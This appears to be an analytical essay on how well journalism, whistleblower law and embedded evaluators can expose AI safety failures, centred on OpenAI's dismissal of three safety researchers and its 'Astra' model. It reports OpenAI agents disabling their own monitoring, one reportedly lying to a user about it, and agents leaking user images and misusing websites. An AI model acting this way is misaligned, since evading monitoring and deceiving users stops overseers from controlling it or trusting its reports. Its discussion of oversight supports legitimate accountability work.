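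OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. On October 9 it added that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in an open letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. Wang says the company told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI later said it had no problem with the access itself.

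All three fired researchers deny being The Information's source, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Greenblatt also denies it. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests (NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*). OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were justified.

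The dismissals could frighten other staff whichever account is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. But not everyone stopped talking, since the *Journal*'s investigation, published after the dismissals, cites people familiar with arguments inside OpenAI. There are also many potential sources. Wang said, in a post reprinted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the American government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signers were 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier developers.

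The law gives employees of AI developers some protection, but little of it covers talking to a reporter. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bars developers from enforcing contracts that stop employees from disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of the law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to the press. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, nevertheless credits the law with recognising that staff need a secure channel and should know their rights.

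LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, identifies further gaps:

- Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents can safely report a catastrophic risk if nobody has broken the law.
- The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators.
- A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
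- The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than one fifty-thousandth of that. An employee can also sue for damages.

SB 53 would probably have done little for the three researchers. It probably covered them as safety staff, but Greenblatt was not among the people they could safely tell. It would also be hard to show that a model that conceals more of its reasoning threatens 50 lives in one incident. Retaliation is difficult to prove too. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 does help, however, by shifting the burden of proof to the employer once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed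 to the dismissal.

European law gives whistleblowers more protection. The EU's whistleblower directive can protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger, and the EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act. The directive covers contractors and, as LawAI points out, family members, but an employee in San Francisco generally cannot rely on it. In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act that would cover contractors as well as employees. He tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

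Documents are even harder to get than sources. Records requests apply only to public bodies, so a reporter cannot use one to demand OpenAI's test logs. In other industries, reporters get around this by asking the regulator for whatever the company has sent it. SB 53 prevents this in California. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But according to the text on CounselStack, the law exempts the incident reports from the state's public records act, along with employees' reports of danger and companies' assessments of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally.

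From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary with anonymised, combined figures. A reporter in California may learn from it how many incidents the office reviewed, but not which developer had them. In Flint, by contrast, reporters used government records to show that the state had dropped two samples with high lead levels. Some secrecy is justified because a report may describe a flaw that attackers could still use, but the exemption has no date after which the reports become public.

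### Outside traces: partly met

Outsiders can often check what an AI system does to them or their property, but seldom what it does inside the company:

| Failure | Where the evidence is | How a reporter can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives dangerous answers | In the product and in users' conversations | Repeat the question or ask users for transcripts |
| An agent misuses someone else's website | On the open web or the owner's servers | Read edit histories and access logs |
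| An agent uploads users' files to other services | On those services | Find the files, then question the developer |
| An agent disables its own monitoring | In the developer's logs | Wait for the developer or an insider to disclose it |
| Managers ignore a safety warning | In internal messages | Persuade an insider to talk |

Reporters are best placed to detect safety failures in chatbots. Testing a chatbot is easier than finding a Firestone tire that is about to fail, because anyone can open an account and ask the same question a hundred times.

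Agents have also left traces outside the company. On September 25, Reuters revealed that 53 images supplied by ChatGPT users had ended up on outside services because of OpenAI's agents, according to Perfil's *OpenAI despidió a tres investigadores*. OpenAI acknowledged the incident and said it had removed most of the images. The images had been on servers that OpenAI did not control, so other people could have found them. But someone also has to recognise such a trace. The edits on DseWiki had been public for about three months before outsiders connected them with OpenAI.

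By contrast, only OpenAI's own disclosure revealed that its models had disabled monitoring systems in two cases. In one, Astra reportedly lied to the user about it (The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*), so even the user might not have noticed.

The newest models are the hardest to check, because developers train and test them before anyone outside can use them. If better containment keeps agents off the open web, outsiders will be safer, but reporters may have fewer signs of how the agents behave inside the company.

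### Time and skill: met

Several well-staffed newsrooms compete to cover the large AI developers, which was not true of the smelter in Tampa. Reporters can also ask outside researchers to examine technical evidence, as Reuters did with DseWiki. Coverage may be uneven, though, since seven of the ten AI cases compared earlier involved OpenAI. Its models may have caused more trouble, or reporters may have watched it more closely. If reporters did watch it more closely, a hazard at a less prominent developer could go unnoticed for longer.

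The Astra story shows how much a skilled reporter can establish about a model whose design is secret. A language model processes text through a fixed series of steps called layers, and a large model may have about 100. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that since 2024, models have solved longer problems by writing intermediate results on a scratchpad, known as the chain of thought, and reading them back in. People can also read the scratchpad for signs that the model is planning something harmful. OpenAI's researchers used these scratchpads to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

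A model with recurrence can send the result from its last layer back to the first as a list of thousands of numbers, instead of turning every intermediate result into words. This is faster, but people cannot read the numbers, and the science of interpreting them is still at an early stage.

The Information reported that Astra used a version of this technique called recurrent depth. The report relied on one source familiar with the model's development, according to Perfil. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused" but also raised concerns about an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. He said the company was committed to keeping the chain of thought readable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*).

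A reporter checking the story would need to separate two claims. The first is that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models. OpenAI largely conceded this in a blog post saying its ability to monitor the model had "decreased", according to Mint's *Caution*, an opinion article critical of the company. Safety researchers also said that Astra reasoned less in visible text, according to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Now that the model is on sale, a reporter can work with such researchers to compare how well Astra and older models solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

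The evidence is much weaker for the other claim, that recurrent depth caused the change. A model might write less because its developer trained it to be brief, so no one can infer its design from its answers alone. The denial is also vague, because "confused" does not identify the error. The leak inquiry suggests that the article contained something real, but a company might also investigate a leak that a reporter had misunderstood. A second source with direct knowledge, or a design document, would settle the matter.

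Gates had faced a similar choice over MCAS and waited months until he could see Boeing's certification document. Waiting might have given The Information a stronger story, but OpenAI launched Astra within days. Publishing was defensible because the claim that mattered most to the public, that Astra would be harder to monitor, held up. The remaining doubt comes from OpenAI's secrecy, which a more skilled reporter would also have faced.

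### Independence: partly met

Many publishers now have a financial interest in the companies they cover. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, agreed in May 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI in a deal the *Journal* valued at more than $250 million over five years. Vox Media signed with OpenAI the same month, less than two weeks after Vox exposed the exit agreements. Reuters licensed its news to Meta later that year. But the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023.

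Critics fear that publishers will hesitate to offend a company that pays them. A newspaper that is suing a developer has a temptation to make that developer look worse. News organisations reply that their business staff have no say over coverage, and they commonly disclose these payments and lawsuits in their articles.

Their reporting supports this reply. The *Journal* reported on the Tumbler Ridge account and the dismissals after its owner signed a deal with OpenAI, and Reuters exposed Meta's chatbot rules after signing its own deal with Meta. The payments also give a developer little leverage over a large publisher. At $50 million a year, OpenAI's would be about half a percent of News Corp's annual revenue of roughly $10 billion, a far smaller share than local newspapers earned from advertising. But a small publisher could depend much more on a licensing deal, and readers never learn which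 stories an editor decided not to pursue.

The lawsuit matters most when a *Times* story depends on unnamed sources, as with the reports that OpenAI had ignored its staff's warnings. When the main evidence is a document that the developer confirms, readers have less need to trust the newspaper's motives.

Charitable funding raises a similar problem. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporters to cover AI at established news organisations, and some of its money comes from donors who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Future Perfect, the section of Vox that published the exit agreements, also accepts grants. Critics say this money draws attention from harm that AI already causes to speculative dangers. The organisations reply that donors do not control their stories. This is an adequate answer for a story whose evidence others can check, as they could in Flint, where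 a foundation paid for Guyette's post, but it does not address the worry that donors influence which subjects have a reporter.

Reporters also depend on AI safety researchers for technical help, and many of these researchers want tighter control of developers. *60 Minutes* similarly relied on a consultant who worked for people suing Audi. Relying on such researchers did little harm in the DseWiki case, because they worked from public records and OpenAI confirmed their main finding.

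### Time for a warning to help: partly met

Reporting can help when harm keeps happening. OpenAI's agents used one website after another in 2026, so the first reports could still help the owners of other sites. Early reports about chatbots that harm users one at a time could likewise help other users.

It is less clear whether the most serious dangers from AI would first appear as injuries that reporters could investigate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which gives society time to adapt. If so, reporters could warn people after the first injuries, as they did with Firestone tires.

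Others expect a disaster that leaves no second chance. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and several co-authors, treats unreadable reasoning as a step towards AI systems that escape human monitoring. President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Past incidents have been far smaller, so nobody can use them to settle the disagreement. If Coxon is right, reporting that starts only after people are harmed will come too late, as it would have in Bhopal, and useful warnings would have to come from reporting on near misses.

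Even a lesser danger can develop too quickly for journalists to report it in time. In late October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the Hugging Face breach, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). A replay is an easier test than a live attack, because the company already knows what happened. Still, 30 hours would be enough time for OpenAI to stop its own agents, while a reporter would need far longer to find a source, check the story and ask for comment.

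Legislators take even longer. Fifteen months passed between the "right to warn" letter and the signing of SB 53, and Grassley's bill had been pending for almost 18 months by early November. By the time a law takes effect, developers may have replaced the model that prompted it. Reporters can therefore do more about lasting problems, such as secrecy or weak testing, than about a fault in one model.

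### An authority able and willing to act: not met

Officials have responded to several press reports about AI, but mostly by asking questions:

| Who acted | What followed the report | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Hawley | Inquiry into Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Demand records and hold hearings |
| Canada's minister for AI | Summoned OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge account, February 2026 | Apply political pressure |
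| Twenty House Democrats | Letter to OpenAI about the dismissals, October 2026 | Ask for answers |
| US Commerce Department | Restricted a data centre company, November 2026 | Limit what American firms may sell to it |

The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13. According to Constantin, they wanted the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep its most capable models on hold until independent oversight was in place. As members of the minority, they could not force the company to do either.

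California has more formal authority, but LawAI doubts it is enough. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law. OpenAI said in September that it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world, according to The Next Web, but this cooperation does not give the agencies power over its models.

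The European Commission comes closest to meeting the condition. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. After the DseWiki story, however, it confirmed only that it had received an incident report.

The last case in the table shows how much existing legal powers matter. On October 29, the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies on November 23. The department had already investigated the company for months and a political scandal over Nvidia was growing, so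 the *Times* does not deserve all the credit. But officials could act within 25 days of the article because they did not need a new law.

Federal officials have no comparable power over a dangerous AI model. The Frontier Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senators have also discussed letting the secretary send government auditors to test companies' products. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reposted Reuters story, described that proposal as unlikely to become law because Trump had suggested that existing powers were adequate.

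The November elections improved the prospects for oversight more than for legislation. Democrats won majorities in both houses, so they can issue subpoenas from January 2027. Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the topics planned for oversight. Trahan was rewriting the Frontier Act to expand incident reporting, possibly without Obernolte's support. But the Democrats will hold only about 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

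For now, the effect of reporting depends largely on whether developers choose to respond, as OpenAI did when it gave up its exit agreements and set itself disclosure deadlines.

### Could embedded evaluators replace reporters?

Evaluators who work inside an AI developer can see evidence that reporters may never get. In October 2026, Anthropic announced it would give staff from METR "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools. OpenAI said it had run a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. If an agent disabled its monitoring during a test, an evaluator could read the logs that week, but a reporter might wait months for a source to mention it.

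This argument supports having evaluators more strongly than it supports doing without reporters. Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR, except in certain categories, including model architectures, where it considered the risk of leaks too high. Recurrent depth, which Astra allegedly uses, is an architectural feature. If Anthropic adopted a similar design, METR's staff might not learn of it from the company, though they might notice that the model had become harder to monitor. A reporter with a source who knew about the design could know more than METR's staff.

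Developers can also limit what evaluators publish. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from the pilot. During the earlier Hugging Face investigation, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property hidden, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access. METR's report covered only what OpenAI let it see, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, but readers of a redacted report cannot tell whether OpenAI removed a trade secret or something embarrassing.

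Evaluators need employees to speak frankly almost as much as reporters do, because someone has to tell them which of a company's many logs to read. Wang said after the dismissals that she was worried staff would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". She and her two colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but a published rule would protect staff more than that assurance does.

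Most evaluators also have a narrower job than reporters. An agreement to test models may not cover a chatbot's rules for talking to children, a decision not to call the police or the dismissal of a colleague. Reporters can investigate all of these without the developer's permission. They can also tell the public when a company restricts its evaluators, as the *Journal* did when it reported METR's statement about the redactions.
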